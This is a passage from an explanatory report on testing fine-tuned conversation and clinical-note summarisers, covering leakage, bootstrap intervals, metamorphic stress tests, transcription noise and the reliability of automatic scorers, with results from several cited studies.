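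Conversations from a different channel usually differ in other ways too. *Does the Voice Matter?* used real calls to a clinical voice agent to test detectors trained on acted speech. One detector's balanced accuracy fell from 77.4% on acted speech to 68.0% on the calls, where guessing would score 50%. The calls differed from the acted scenes in speakers, subject and recording conditions, and the callers were not acting, so the drop can't be attributed to any one difference. The contractor's calls would also differ from the company's own in several ways. A low score on the contractor's calls would be a good reason not to use the tool on them, but finding the cause would take further tests that change one property at a time.

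### What seven conversations can support

Chowdhury, Chowdhury and Lukkarinen (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned LLM Model For Medical Transcription*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to turn transcripts of Finnish consultations into clinical documents. They had only seven dialogues, all acted by students at one university, so they used seven-fold cross-validation. They trained the model seven times, leaving out a different dialogue each time, and averaged the scores on the dialogues left out.

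The average ROUGE-L was 0.498, but scores for single dialogues ranged from 0.316 to 0.583. A rough 95% interval for the average, calculated from the seven scores, is 0.41 to 0.58. This interval is somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats the seven scores as independent, although any two of the models shared five training dialogues.

The file names also record which group of students made each dialogue. One group made three dialogues and two groups made two each, so whenever the researchers tested on a dialogue, the model had trained on at least one other by the same group. Holding out one group at a time would have taken only three rounds of training and shown whether the method works for new speakers.

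The study supports only the narrow claim that a model tuned on six of these dialogues can produce a document that moderately resembles the reference for a seventh, but Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the results support the model's readiness for use in Finnish clinical systems. They acknowledge that they have no score for the base model, so it is unknown how much the tuning contributed. Cross-validation also evaluates the training recipe, averaged over seven slightly different models, and a hospital would not necessarily install any of them.

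### Leakage

Leakage means that information from the test set has reached the model before the test. It most commonly happens through near-duplicates, which are test samples that almost match training samples. *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* (2022) compared every test sample in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, with the training set. One test sample differed from a training sample only in the speaker markers "A" and "B". Models trained on the duplicates needed more passes over the data before their test scores levelled off, so a team watching those scores could mistake memorising for progress.

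This matters for summarisation because DialogSum takes some of its dialogues from DailyDialog, as Kirstein and colleagues note. The 2022 researchers did not examine DialogSum itself, so anyone who uses it should check it for duplicates first.

Synthetic conversations also need checking for people who appear in both the training and test sets. In *Generating Synthetic Doctor-Patient Conversations for Long-form Audio Summarization*, Labrak, Grünert and colleagues (2026) first asked a language model for consultations without further guidance, and found only three different doctor–patient pairs in 2,800 dialogues. Any random split would have put the same people in both sets. The researchers then gave the model profiles with set ages, occupations, temperaments and reasons for the visit.

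In 2022, Li and colleagues used a simple check for overlap between test and pre-training data. They calculated ROUGE-2 recall, the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that a document contains, between each reference summary in the SAMSum test set and each pre-training document. When the documents came from DialogSum, 3% of the test summaries reached a recall of 0.4 and 1% reached 0.6. The method takes little computation and catches copied text, but it can miss a paraphrase of the same conversation.

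Leakage into the base model is harder to find, because few developers publish their training text. It can even reverse the comparison between a tuned model and its base. Diack and colleagues tuned a speech recogniser from Meta and measured its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. Tuning raised the rate from 0.365 to 0.424 on FLEURS, a public benchmark, but Meta had trained the original recogniser on FLEURS's training data, so this was an in-distribution test for the base model. On Common Voice, which Meta had not used for training, tuning lowered the rate from 0.535 to 0.485 for Amharic and from 0.386 to 0.347 for Oromo.

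An organisation's private transcripts make good test data because they are unlikely to have been in the base model's original training data. Conversations recorded after the base model's release are better still, since they can't have been in it.

A test set also becomes less reliable when a team uses it repeatedly. If the team tries thirty versions of a summariser and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score is luck on those conversations. The usual remedy is to choose between versions on a separate development set and use the final test set only once.

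### The Beyond Transcription Challenge

*The Beyond Transcription Challenge* (Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that put several of these precautions into practice. Nine teams built systems that listen to a consultation and write a SOAP note, a clinical note with sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the examination finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. The rules forbade an intermediate transcript. Teams received 7,200 synthetic consultations for training and 400 for development. The organisers then sent them 875 recordings in random order and told them not to change their systems. Of these, 600 were synthetic, 272 were acted interviews about respiratory illness, and three were more realistic recordings made at a workshop. Those three were also acted, but with a single microphone, and one speaker had a strong accent. The organisers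 had never published the three workshop recordings, so no base model can have been trained on them.

A language model wrote the synthetic dialogues one turn at a time, and a speech program voiced them. No speaker appeared in both training and test data, but the synthetic test was otherwise in-distribution, because one model wrote all the dialogues and another wrote all the reference notes. The dialogues are also unlike real talk. Doctors' turns average 50 words and patients' 56, compared with 19 and 12 in a public set of acted consultations.

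To limit invention, the model that wrote the references, Kimi K2 Thinking, first listed the facts in the transcript with a supporting quotation for each, then wrote the note from that list alone. Labrak and colleagues acknowledge that references written by a model rather than a physician may have biased content. The organisers used the same method for the acted and realistic recordings, so the style of the reference notes stayed the same, although a change of note style can make a tuned model perform much worse when it moves to a new organisation.

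The ranking used a concept score. A program extracts the medical terms from the system's note and from the reference, using a standard vocabulary and a recogniser for medical names, and compares the two sets:

$$P=\frac{|C_{\text{note}}\cap C_{\text{ref}}|}{|C_{\text{note}}|}\qquad R=\frac{|C_{\text{note}}\cap C_{\text{ref}}|}{|C_{\text{ref}}|}\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference contains cough, fever, asthma, inhaler and chest X-ray, and the note contains cough, fever, asthma and smoking. Three concepts match, so precision *P* is 3/4, recall *R* is 3/5 and the score *F* is 0.67. The final score is the average over all consultations. The program doesn't detect negation, so it counts "denies cough" as a mention of cough.

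A team from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) won both size classes. In *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Olev and Alumäe (2026) describe how they tuned two open speech models, Voxtral Small with 24 billion weights and Voxtral Mini with 3 billion. They first trained both with LoRA to imitate the reference notes, then applied reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of the GRPO method that Karouzos and colleagues used. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight notes for each consultation, and the reward for each note was its concept score. This step raised the concept score on the development data by 0.04 to 0.05.

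The team also entered a second small system, which lists facts before it writes the note. These are the concept scores:

| TalTech system | Tuned on | 600 synthetic | 272 acted | 3 realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Transcripts | 0.563 | 0.555 | 0.607 |
| Small | Audio | 0.543 | 0.505 | 0.534 |
| Small, facts first | Transcripts | 0.526 | 0.510 | 0.549 |

The large system's score fell by 0.008 on the acted recordings, and the main small system's fell by 0.038. Chun's group gives margins of about 0.006 to 0.010 on each score, so chance could explain the large system's loss but not the small one's. The results on three recordings can't support any conclusion.

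Olev and Alumäe think the training input may explain the difference. They tuned the large model on written transcripts, and it processed audio only in use, so it could not have adapted to the synthetic voices. The small model trained on those voices directly. They point out that the large model's size could equally be the reason. The facts-first system is weak evidence for the training-input explanation, because it is small, the team's results table lists its training input as transcripts, and it lost only 0.016. However, its extra step of listing facts might also explain the small loss, and the team prefers that explanation. A plain small system tuned on transcripts would have been the cleanest test. The team trained one, which scored 0.544 on the development audio, but did not submit it.

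A model judge also rated every note from 1 to 5 against the conversation. The large system's coverage, the judge's measure of completeness, fell from 4.50 on synthetic consultations to 4.14 on the others. The reference notes' coverage fell by about as much, from 4.66 to 4.27, so the drop does not show that the system itself got worse. The main small system's coverage fell further, from 4.49 to 3.85, and the share of its claims that the judge considered hallucinated rose from 0.25% to 1.25%.

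The closest result to a base model comes from another team, DirectSense, which prompted Voxtral Mini without tuning it. It scored 0.434 on the synthetic consultations and 0.448 on the acted and realistic ones. TalTech's tuned version of the same model scored 0.109 higher on the synthetic consultations and 0.057 higher on the acted and realistic ones. About half the benefit of tuning disappeared, but the tuned model was still clearly better.

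Across all the systems, concept scores on synthetic consultations correlated at 0.97 or higher with scores on the other recordings. Chun and colleagues take this as evidence that training on synthetic consultations carries over to real recordings. The result is encouraging, but all the recordings were of people acting, so nobody in the challenge tested a system on a real patient's consultation. The interviews also aimed for clear sound and fluent speech, and the style of the reference notes never changed.

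Development scores were a less dependable guide for at least one team. In *Speech-to-SOAP*, Ugan, Retkowski and colleagues (2026) submitted two systems with nearly identical development scores. The better system scored 0.499 on the development set, 0.495 on the official synthetic test and 0.462 on the acted interviews. The other scored 0.497, 0.389 and 0.337. The better system averaged the weights of three trained versions, and the researchers credit this with reducing overfitting to synthetic speech. That can't be the whole explanation, since the weaker system's score had already dropped by 0.108 on new synthetic speech. Choosing a version that scored well by luck on 400 consultations also seems too small an effect to explain the drop. A team that tested only on the development set would have thought the two systems about equal.

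### Comparing the tuned model with its base model

The broadband company can now put its test sets to use. Suppose that it takes 100 held-out calls of its own and 100 of the contractor's, and has both the fine-tuned model and the base model, with a good prompt, summarise all 200. A summary passes if it contains every key fact and nothing unsupported. These are invented pass rates in per cent:

| | Own calls | Contractor's calls |
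|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 85 | 70 |
| Base model | 68 | 65 |
| Benefit of tuning | 17 | 5 |

The generalisation gap is 85 − 70 = 15 points. The base model scores 3 points lower on the contractor's calls, which suggests that they are slightly harder to summarise. The other 12 points are gains that tuning produced on the company's own calls but not on the contractor's.

The remaining benefit of 5 points comes from only 100 calls, so it could be luck. A paired bootstrap estimates how much luck matters. For each call *i*, the company subtracts the base model's score from the tuned model's:

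$$d_i = s_i^{\text{tuned}} - s_i^{\text{base}}$$

When calls are scored pass or fail, *d* is 1 if only the tuned model passes, −1 if only the base model passes, and 0 if they agree. Suppose that on the contractor's calls both models pass on 55, only the tuned model on 15, only the base model on 10, and neither on 20. The average difference is (15 − 10) / 100, or 5 points. A computer then draws 100 calls at random from these 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. It does this 10,000 times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining results range from −5 to 15 points.

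On this evidence, tuning might make summaries of the contractor's calls slightly worse or much better. If only the tuned model passes on 21 of the company's own calls and only the base model passes on 4, the interval is 8 to 26 points, which shows a clear benefit. With 500 of the contractor's calls and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.6 to 9.4 points, but few companies could have people check that many summaries.

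Pairing matters because some calls are hard for both models. If the company had resampled each model's results separately, as though they came from different calls, the interval for the contractor's calls would have been about −8 to 18. But the generalisation gap compares different calls, so the company has to resample its own calls and the contractor's separately. This gives an interval of 4 to 26 for the 15-point gap.

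The bootstrap assumes that the calls are independent. If one customer made ten of them, the test should resample whole customers, or the confidence interval will be too narrow. Diack's group resampled single utterances, although its corpus averages about 87 per speaker, so it probably overstated the significance of its results. The bootstrap also treats the two models as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The same group reported this variation after training each recogniser at least three times per language, 192 models in all.

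## Stress tests with altered transcripts

When a summariser does badly on conversations from another source, a stress test can help to find the cause. The tester changes one thing at a time in a transcript, has the model summarise both versions and compares the summaries. The summary should contain the same facts after a harmless change, such as a few typing errors, but should reflect a change that matters, such as a new appointment date.

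Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write each test as an implication:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x,x')\Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x),f(x'))$$

Here *x* is the original transcript, *x*′ is the altered one and *f* is the model. For the broadband call, the input relation might be "*x*′ is *x* with a greeting added" and the output relation might be "both summaries contain the same facts". The model fails the test when the transcripts satisfy the input relation but the summaries don't satisfy the output relation.

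These tests need no reference summary, so an organisation can run them on its newest or strangest calls. However, they can raise false alarms, for instance when an automatic paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning of a text. Cho's team ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 across a range of language tasks, and 18% failed on average. When the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults.

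### Harmless alterations to conversations

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues applied the method to conversation summarisers. They fine-tuned BART, Pegasus and T5, each with fewer than a billion weights, on TweetSumm, TODSum and SAMSum in turn. They also prompted Llama-2-70B, DIAL-BART0 and FLAN-T5, none of which had been trained on TweetSumm. DIAL-BART0 and FLAN-T5 are versions of BART and T5 trained to follow instructions. All six models are weak by present standards.

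Some alterations changed the wording within turns. To imitate typing errors, the researchers removed punctuation, changed capitals and replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, but did not change names. To imitate grammatical errors, they dropped words such as "the" and produced sentences like "She like apples". They also swapped adjectives for synonyms, changed word endings and applied rules that turn text into a synthetic version of African American Vernacular English. Where an alteration could affect several words in a turn, each word had a 20% chance of changing.

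Other alterations added or rearranged whole turns without adding information. In one, a speaker asks to hear something again and the other rephrases it. In another, a speaker asks for a few minutes, the other agrees, and the first thanks them for waiting.

A change in the model's summary is a fault only if the altered conversation still means the same thing. The researchers therefore had two annotators read 480 altered dialogues and decide whether the original reference summary still fitted, with a third annotator to break ties. The summary still fitted in 97.5% of cases.

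### Three measures of change

Gupta's team used three formulas. In each, *y* is the reference summary and "score" measures the similarity between two texts. The main results use BERTScore as the score.

$$\Delta_{\text{consistency}}=1-\text{score}(f(x),f(x'))$$

$$\Delta_{\text{saliency}}=\frac{|\text{score}(y,f(x))-\text{score}(y,f(x'))|}{\text{score}(y,f(x))}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac{|\text{score}(x,f(x))-\text{score}(x,f(x'))|}{\text{score}(x,f(x))}$$

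Consistency compares the two summaries with each other. Saliency compares each with the reference, assuming that the reference contains what matters. Faithfulness compares each with the original transcript, using only BERTScore precision, which estimates how much of the summary the transcript supports. A higher value means a less robust model.

If a summary scores 0.80 against the reference before the alteration and 0.70 after it, the change in saliency is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. It is also 12.5% if the score rises to 0.90, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. The measures therefore show how much a model's output changes, and a model can score badly on them without its summaries getting worse.

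The researchers acknowledge another problem with measuring consistency. There are many good ways to summarise one conversation, so a model that rewords its summary without losing any facts will look inconsistent.

### Biases towards repeated, opening and long turns

The table shows the average change in consistency, in per cent, for the three fine-tuned models after each alteration to the dialogue's structure.

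| Alteration | TweetSumm | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting added at the start | 20.0 | 32.9 |
| One turn repeated on request | 18.0 | 27.3 |
| One turn split into pieces of five words | 16.7 | 11.6 |
| Request to wait | 14.2 | 22.2 |
| Closing remark added at the end | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Consecutive turns by one speaker joined | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Adding a greeting changed the summaries about twice as much as adding a closing remark, though neither carries any information. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the models give more weight to the first turn. That bias suits TweetSumm but not calls that open with small talk. Splitting a long turn also changed the summaries more than joining short ones, which suggests that the models give more weight to long turns too.

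In one repetition test, a customer asked what had happened to a delayed train, and the agent explained that there were animals on the line. The model's summary included this explanation. When the researchers had the customer ask the agent to repeat a later message, about trying to affect few customers and where to send a complaint, the new summary included that message and left out the animals. In a follow-up test on TweetSumm, repeating the turn least relevant to the reference summary changed saliency by 14.5% for BART, compared with 12.4% for the most relevant turn. The differences were of similar size for Pegasus and T5.

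Typing, grammar and language-use errors had roughly equal effects. The exact figures are doubtful, because one row of the breakdown by error type appears twice under different headings.

The researchers also paid people to rate how similar the two summaries were in each of 160 pairs from TweetSumm. These ratings put the alterations in much the same order as BERTScore did, except for requests to wait. The two measures differed on the size of the changes.

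### Why prompted models changed more

On TweetSumm, the prompted models changed far more than the fine-tuned ones, although an organisation might expect a model that has learned narrow habits to be more fragile. Each cell gives two percentage changes, the first after alterations within turns and the second after alterations to the dialogue.

| Model | Consistency | Saliency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
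| Fine-tuned (average of three) | 17.4 / 16.8 | 15.0 / 11.1 | 23.6 / 15.1 |
| DIAL-BART0, prompted | 30.4 / 34.3 | 21.8 / 26.4 | 37.1 / 47.1 |
| FLAN-T5, prompted | 38.2 / 44.1 | 41.4 / 39.9 | 46.8 / 48.2 |
| Llama-2-70B, prompted | 47.1 / 54.5 | 35.2 / 33.6 | 33.2 / 31.7 |

The row for Llama-2 is uncertain because the same six figures appear in the results for ROUGE-L, so one of the two sets must be a copying mistake. The order of the models doesn't depend on that row, since the other two prompted models also changed about twice as much as the tuned ones under ROUGE-L.

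Much of the difference probably comes from wording. TweetSumm's references all follow the same two-sentence pattern, so a model tuned on them has few ways to phrase a summary, while a prompted model can structure each summary differently. The TODSum results support this explanation, because its references follow a template and the tuned models' consistency changed by only 3% to 7%. But their faithfulness changed by 19% to 52%, with margins of error of up to 30 points. The researchers explain that only the details in the template can vary. A summary that names the wrong hotel is almost identical to the correct one, so it can score high on consistency despite a serious error.

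SummaC, which uses a classifier to estimate whether the source supports the summary, shows differences in the same direction. By this measure, faithfulness changed by 2% to 4% for the tuned models and 5% to 8% for DIAL-BART0 and FLAN-T5, a much smaller gap than in the table. Llama-2 still changed by 13% to 18%. However, Wang (2025), in *Student Research Abstract*, found SummaC unreliable for dialogue, so this evidence is weak.

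Saliency also changed more in the prompted models, which could mean that they picked different facts and didn't only reword the same ones. But rewording alone can change a summary's score against the reference. People would have to compare the facts in the summaries to settle this, and Gupta's team left human evaluation of Llama-2's summaries for later work.

The comparison also favours the tuned models, because each one summarised altered versions of the kind of conversation it had trained on. It shows that tuning made them steadier on familiar conversations with small defects, but not how they would handle the contractor's calls. A tester who wants to compare a tuned model with its base model should count the key facts that remain in each summary after the transcript is altered, rather than measure how similar the summaries are. If the model's output varies from run to run, the tester should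 also summarise the unaltered transcript twice to see how much the summary changes without any alteration.

### Speech recognition errors

Gupta's team worked with written dialogues, but a support centre's transcripts mostly come from speech recognition, which researchers usually judge by word error rate.

Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, tested how much transcription error a summariser can tolerate. They took 35 QMSum meetings with 281 summarisation questions, converted the transcripts to speech, added echo and office sounds at five volumes, and transcribed the audio with a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper. Including the original transcript and a transcription of the audio without added noise, this gave seven versions of each meeting, with word error rates from 0 to about 0.9.

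Four models answered every question from every version of the transcript, using only a prompt. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's seven answers in pairs and awarded two points for a win and one for a tie. The lowest word error rate at which a model scored significantly fewer points than on the original transcript was 0.07 for Llama-3-8B, 0.20 for Mistral-7B, 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini.

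These thresholds aren't safety limits, because with more meetings, smaller losses would become statistically significant and the thresholds would fall. Each model's answers competed only with its own answers, so the scores measure how steeply each model declines and can't show which one summarises best. Shapira's team does, however, say that GPT-4o-mini leads when there is little noise.

The kind of error mattered as well as the number of errors. The researchers repaired one type of word at a time and measured the improvement per word repaired. Repairing names gave the largest improvement per word for three of the four models, while repairing adverbs made GPT-4o-mini's answers slightly worse. In the noisiest transcripts, repairing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs together cut the word error rate from about 0.9 to 0.4. GPT-4o-mini's answers from the repaired transcripts were much better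 than those from unrepaired transcripts with the same error rate. Lost names may be one reason the French political debates were so hard to summarise.

A stronger summariser doesn't remove the problem. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (*Beyond WER*, 2026) used Whisper-large-v3 to transcribe recordings of 272 acted consultations, and Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, to summarise the transcripts. They added steady background noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic to the recordings, and kept the summariser's instructions and settings fixed. GPT-5.2 graded each structured note from 1 to 5 against facts that physicians had checked, and the researchers counted a grade of 1 or 2 as unsafe. They also recorded whether the note assigned the patient the same level of urgency as the note from the clean recording.

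| Audio | Word error rate (%) | Unsafe notes (%) | Same urgency as clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5 | 13.6 | – |
| Speech 15 decibels above the noise | 17.3 | 27.2 | 93.0 |
| Speech 10 decibels above the noise | 18.0 | 25.7 | 92.7 |
| Speech 5 decibels above the noise | 20.6 | 40.4 | 91.5 |

With the quietest noise, the word error rate rose by only 0.71 points, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. If the summariser had reacted to small changes at random, some notes would have become safer and others less safe, and the total would have stayed about the same. Background voices had a larger effect, making 66.9% of the notes unsafe at 15 decibels.

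Even a few recognition errors can change what a patient appears to say. "Two hours" of intense pain became "two days", and "3 or 4 flights of stairs" became "three or four steps". In another recording the recogniser lost the word "don't", so a patient who had seen no circular rash seemed to report one. At the loudest background noise, the share of consultations with at least one such negation error rose from 19.1% to 39.7%.

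The urgency level stayed the same in more than nine out of ten consultations (last column of the table), while unsafe notes became much more common. A tester who checked only whether the urgency level was stable would have passed the system.

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a recogniser's word error rate correlated poorly with clinicians' ratings of the effect of transcription errors in two sets of doctor–patient dialogues. According to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two speech recognition competitions, a language model can compensate for some wrong words and wrong speaker labels when it summarises a meeting. An organisation therefore has to test its own recogniser and summariser together. The simplest way is to have people correct a sample of machine transcripts, run the summariser on both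 versions of each call, and compare the facts in the summaries.

### Making realistic noise

When recordings are scarce, as in medicine, a tester can add errors to clean transcripts instead. Binici, Kashyap and colleagues published a method for this in *MEDSAGE* (2025). They measured how often a speech recogniser makes mistakes and what proportion are wrong, missing or added words. They then randomly marked words in a clean transcript in the same proportions and asked a language model to replace them with similar-sounding words, so "Tylenol" might become "tie-and-all".

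One study used PriMock57, a set of 57 recorded, acted consultations, and measured the overlap between medical terms in the generated and reference notes. Llama-3-8B scored 22.1 on human transcripts and 21.4 on transcripts from Whisper-large, which had a word error rate of 25%. A much smaller Whisper model and another recogniser, Wav2vec2, had almost the same error rates (44% and 45%), but the scores on their transcripts were 19.9 and 17.0. Some errors, such as a lost "no" before a term, don't affect this score.

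Realistic noise gave much better estimates than random noise. For Wav2vec2, the summariser scored 17.0 on the real transcripts and 17.4 or 16.5 on the imitations, depending on the model that wrote them. It scored 11.2 on transcripts with words inserted, deleted and replaced at random, so a stress test with random errors would have made it look much more fragile than it was.

### Training on altered transcripts

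If defects in the transcript cause errors, training on defective transcripts might prevent them. Gupta and colleagues tried this with BART on TweetSumm, altering between 5% and 50% of the training dialogues and testing on dialogues with the same alteration. The best share of altered dialogues was about 40% for typing errors and 45% for language use, but only 15% for greetings and 5% for repetitions. More altered data didn't steadily improve consistency, and they concluded that the method gives no reliable gain.

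Binici's team had more success with speech errors. They tuned three models with LoRA on 1,000 synthetic consultations, either clean or with one, two or three noisy copies of each, and tested them on machine transcripts of PriMock57. These are the scores for medical terms:

| Model | Prompt only | Tuned on clean | Plus one noisy copy | Plus two | Plus three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 19.9 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
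| Mistral-7B | 20.8 | 16.8 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.3 | 21.2 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Tuning on clean transcripts alone either failed to improve scores on noisy transcripts or lowered them. Adding noisy copies to the training data raised the score by up to 16.4% over the prompted model. The paper gives no scores for the tuned models on clean test transcripts, so Mistral's drop in score may come from differences other than noise between the synthetic consultations and the acted ones.

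That figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers reported whichever of the three mixtures scored best on the test set. They also took their sample errors and error rates from PriMock57 itself, so the training noise resembled the test noise. A different recogniser or microphone might remove part of the gain.

Using Llama-3-8B to correct transcript errors before summarising lowered the prompted models' scores by 11% to 23%. The researchers suspect that small models correct errors poorly and can introduce medical terms that nobody mentioned. Jiang's team instead added a second pass after the summary, which removed safety-related statements without an exact quotation from the transcript. Unsafe notes at the loudest background noise fell from 40.4% to 33.5%. This check deliberately sacrifices some completeness.

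### Alterations that should change the summary

Some alterations must change the facts to catch a model that ignores details. A summariser that wrote "The customer had a problem and the agent helped" after every call would pass a test that checked only for consistency. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview of metamorphic testing, gives the example of swapping two people or things in an unequal relation, after which the relation should reverse. A tester can swap two participants' names throughout a meeting transcript and check that the summary swaps the names on their tasks. This would also expose a tuned model that supplies familiar names from its training data.

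User complaints suggest which details to alter. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed feedback from clinicians. Of the safety-related comments, 18.5% were about wrong medication names, doses or instructions, and another 9.5% were about confusion over who said something or who was present.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures when 142 consultations were run through three commercial note-writing products. An AI model searched the 565 notes for errors and discarded those it considered unimportant. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each remaining error, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error remained after this review in 31.3% of notes. The rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are (it ranged from 28% to 97% in a sample of notes), so the individual cases are more useful for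 designing tests. The table pairs four of these cases with similar alterations to the broadband call.

| Detail | What a product got wrong | Alteration to the broadband call | What the summary should now contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's | The customer, not the agent, promises to ring back | The customer will ring |
| Negation | Recorded swollen knees as not swollen | "We may refund" becomes "we can't refund" | No refund |
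| Amount | Recorded half the paracetamol dose | The possible refund is two months' fees, not one | Up to two months' fees |
| Later correction | Recorded a splint that the clinician had just ruled out | Before hanging up, the agent moves the visit from Monday to Tuesday | A visit on Tuesday |

The alteration has to be precise, or a failure will be hard to interpret. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) requires that an altered fact has a new meaning, keeps the same type and grammatical form, and remains plausible in context. For example, "three quarters of primary schools" can become "two thirds of primary schools". To test how a model handles corrections, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a method in which the speaker first gives a wrong value and then corrects it. A model checks that only one value has changed and rejects replacements that add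 information, such as "48 of her closest friends" for "48".

A pass rule for these tests needs to cover both summaries. In the correction test, a pair passes if the original summary gives Monday, the altered one gives Tuesday as the current date, and the other key facts are right in both. Suppose that four models all write "Engineer booked for Monday" after the original call, or leave the date out:

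- After the altered call, one writes "Engineer booked for Tuesday". It passes.
- Another writes "Visit moved from Monday to Tuesday". It also passes, because Monday appears only as the old date.
- A third still writes "Engineer booked for Monday". It fails because it missed the correction.
- The last writes "An engineer will visit" both times. It fails by omission, even though its two summaries are identical and its consistency is perfect.

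A similarity score won't work for this rule, because "booked for Monday" and "booked for Tuesday" are nearly the same text. A person or a carefully checked program has to look for the date. The rule also covers harmless alterations, where every key fact must stay the same however the model words it.

If a model passes the correction test on 20 out of 20 calls, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 calls and no failures, the upper limit is about 5%. The test should include calls from outside the training data, because a tuned model that handles corrections in its own company's calls may miss them in the contractor's. The base model should be tested on the same calls for comparison.

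Karkehabadi's team also turned the idea around to find omissions. Instead of asking for a new summary, they keep the old one, alter a fact in the transcript and measure how much less likely the old summary becomes. Let ℓ(*S* | *X*) be the average log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of summary *S* after reading transcript *X*, which is the training loss with its sign reversed. The effect of altering the fact is

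$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X')$$

Δ should be large if the summary includes the fact, because the altered transcript then contradicts the summary, and close to zero if the summary omits the fact.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, in which one summary contained a chosen fact and the other left it out. They used four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights and averaged Δ over up to three altered versions. Given a random summary with an omission and a random complete one, the method ranked the one with the omission as more suspicious 76% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best method that only read the text reached 64%. A version of the test with a single alteration scored only 53% to 55% when it altered facts other than the chosen one, so the method does respond to the chosen fact.

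But harmless rewording of the transcript also moved the score. When the researchers subtracted the average effect of such rewordings, the single-alteration version fell from 71–78% to 59–62%. Anyone using this test should therefore also reword the chosen sentence without changing its meaning, and distrust the result if Δ is about as large as before.

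## Automatic scores and model judges on new data

Few organisations can have people check every test summary against its transcript, so most comparisons between summarisers rely on an automatic score. The scorer can fail on unseen data too. Its developers fitted or checked it on particular texts, often news articles, and it may misjudge others, as the UniEval consistency score may have done with human-written science summaries. If the score drops on the contractor's calls, the summaries may be worse, the scorer may work badly on such calls, or both. A stable score doesn't prove the summaries are good either, because the scorer may miss errors typical of the new calls.

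### Overlap with a reference

ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with a reference, so using them on a new kind of conversation requires people to write references first. A high score still doesn't mean that the summary is faithful.

*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) measured how well such scores agree with human ratings on SAMSum. Llama-3.1-8B summarised each chat as a list of points, people rated the faithfulness of each point from 1 to 5, and each summary's rating was the average. The table gives the correlation between each automatic score and these ratings.

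| Score | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 |
| Model judge, one grade for the whole summary | 0.16 |
| Model judge, a grade for each point | 0.47 |
| Model judge, yes or no for each point, weighted by its confidence | 0.58 |

A judge that graded the whole summary at once did no better than word overlap, but judging one point at a time roughly tripled the correlation. The researchers acknowledge that part of this advantage may come from the study's design, because people also rated the summaries point by point.

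Overlap scores are better at ranking whole systems than at judging single summaries, because chance errors on single summaries average out. Olev and Alumäe ranked 21 systems from the Beyond Transcription Challenge by concept score and by a model judge's faithfulness grades, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. They warn that agreement on single notes may be weaker and that language models produced both the references and the grades. The correlation was also measured only on the synthetic consultations.

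### Entailment models

An entailment model is a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It needs no reference summary. SummaC, a widely used scorer from 2022, splits the source and the summary into sentences and runs such a model on every pair of source and summary sentences. In the simpler of its two versions, each summary sentence gets the score of the source sentence that best supports it, and the summary's score is the average of these. The other version replaces this rule with a small network trained on labelled summaries.

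*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, warns that the datasets usually used to train entailment models may not match the texts being evaluated. Conversation is a clear case. "Yes, that's fine" supports the statement that the customer accepted a visit on Monday only when read with the agent's preceding question.

*SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of the unreliability on dialogue that Wang found in 2025. Sung's team compressed a Mistral model so heavily that its "summaries" were strings of word fragments in several scripts. The trained version of SummaC gave these an average of 0.60 on Spanish telephone calls, where normal summaries scored 0.64. Normal summaries of Arabic calls scored 0.22. All the calls had been translated into English, so anyone using this score to compare the two languages would have rated the Spanish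 word fragments above real summaries of the Arabic calls.

Long transcripts cause another problem because an entailment model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) found that the model missed summaries with a single altered fact when the relevant passage lay beyond that limit. No method that ran the model only once per summary was usable for summarisation. Checking the source piece by piece worked best but took about twenty times as much computation.

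### SAUCE on telephone calls

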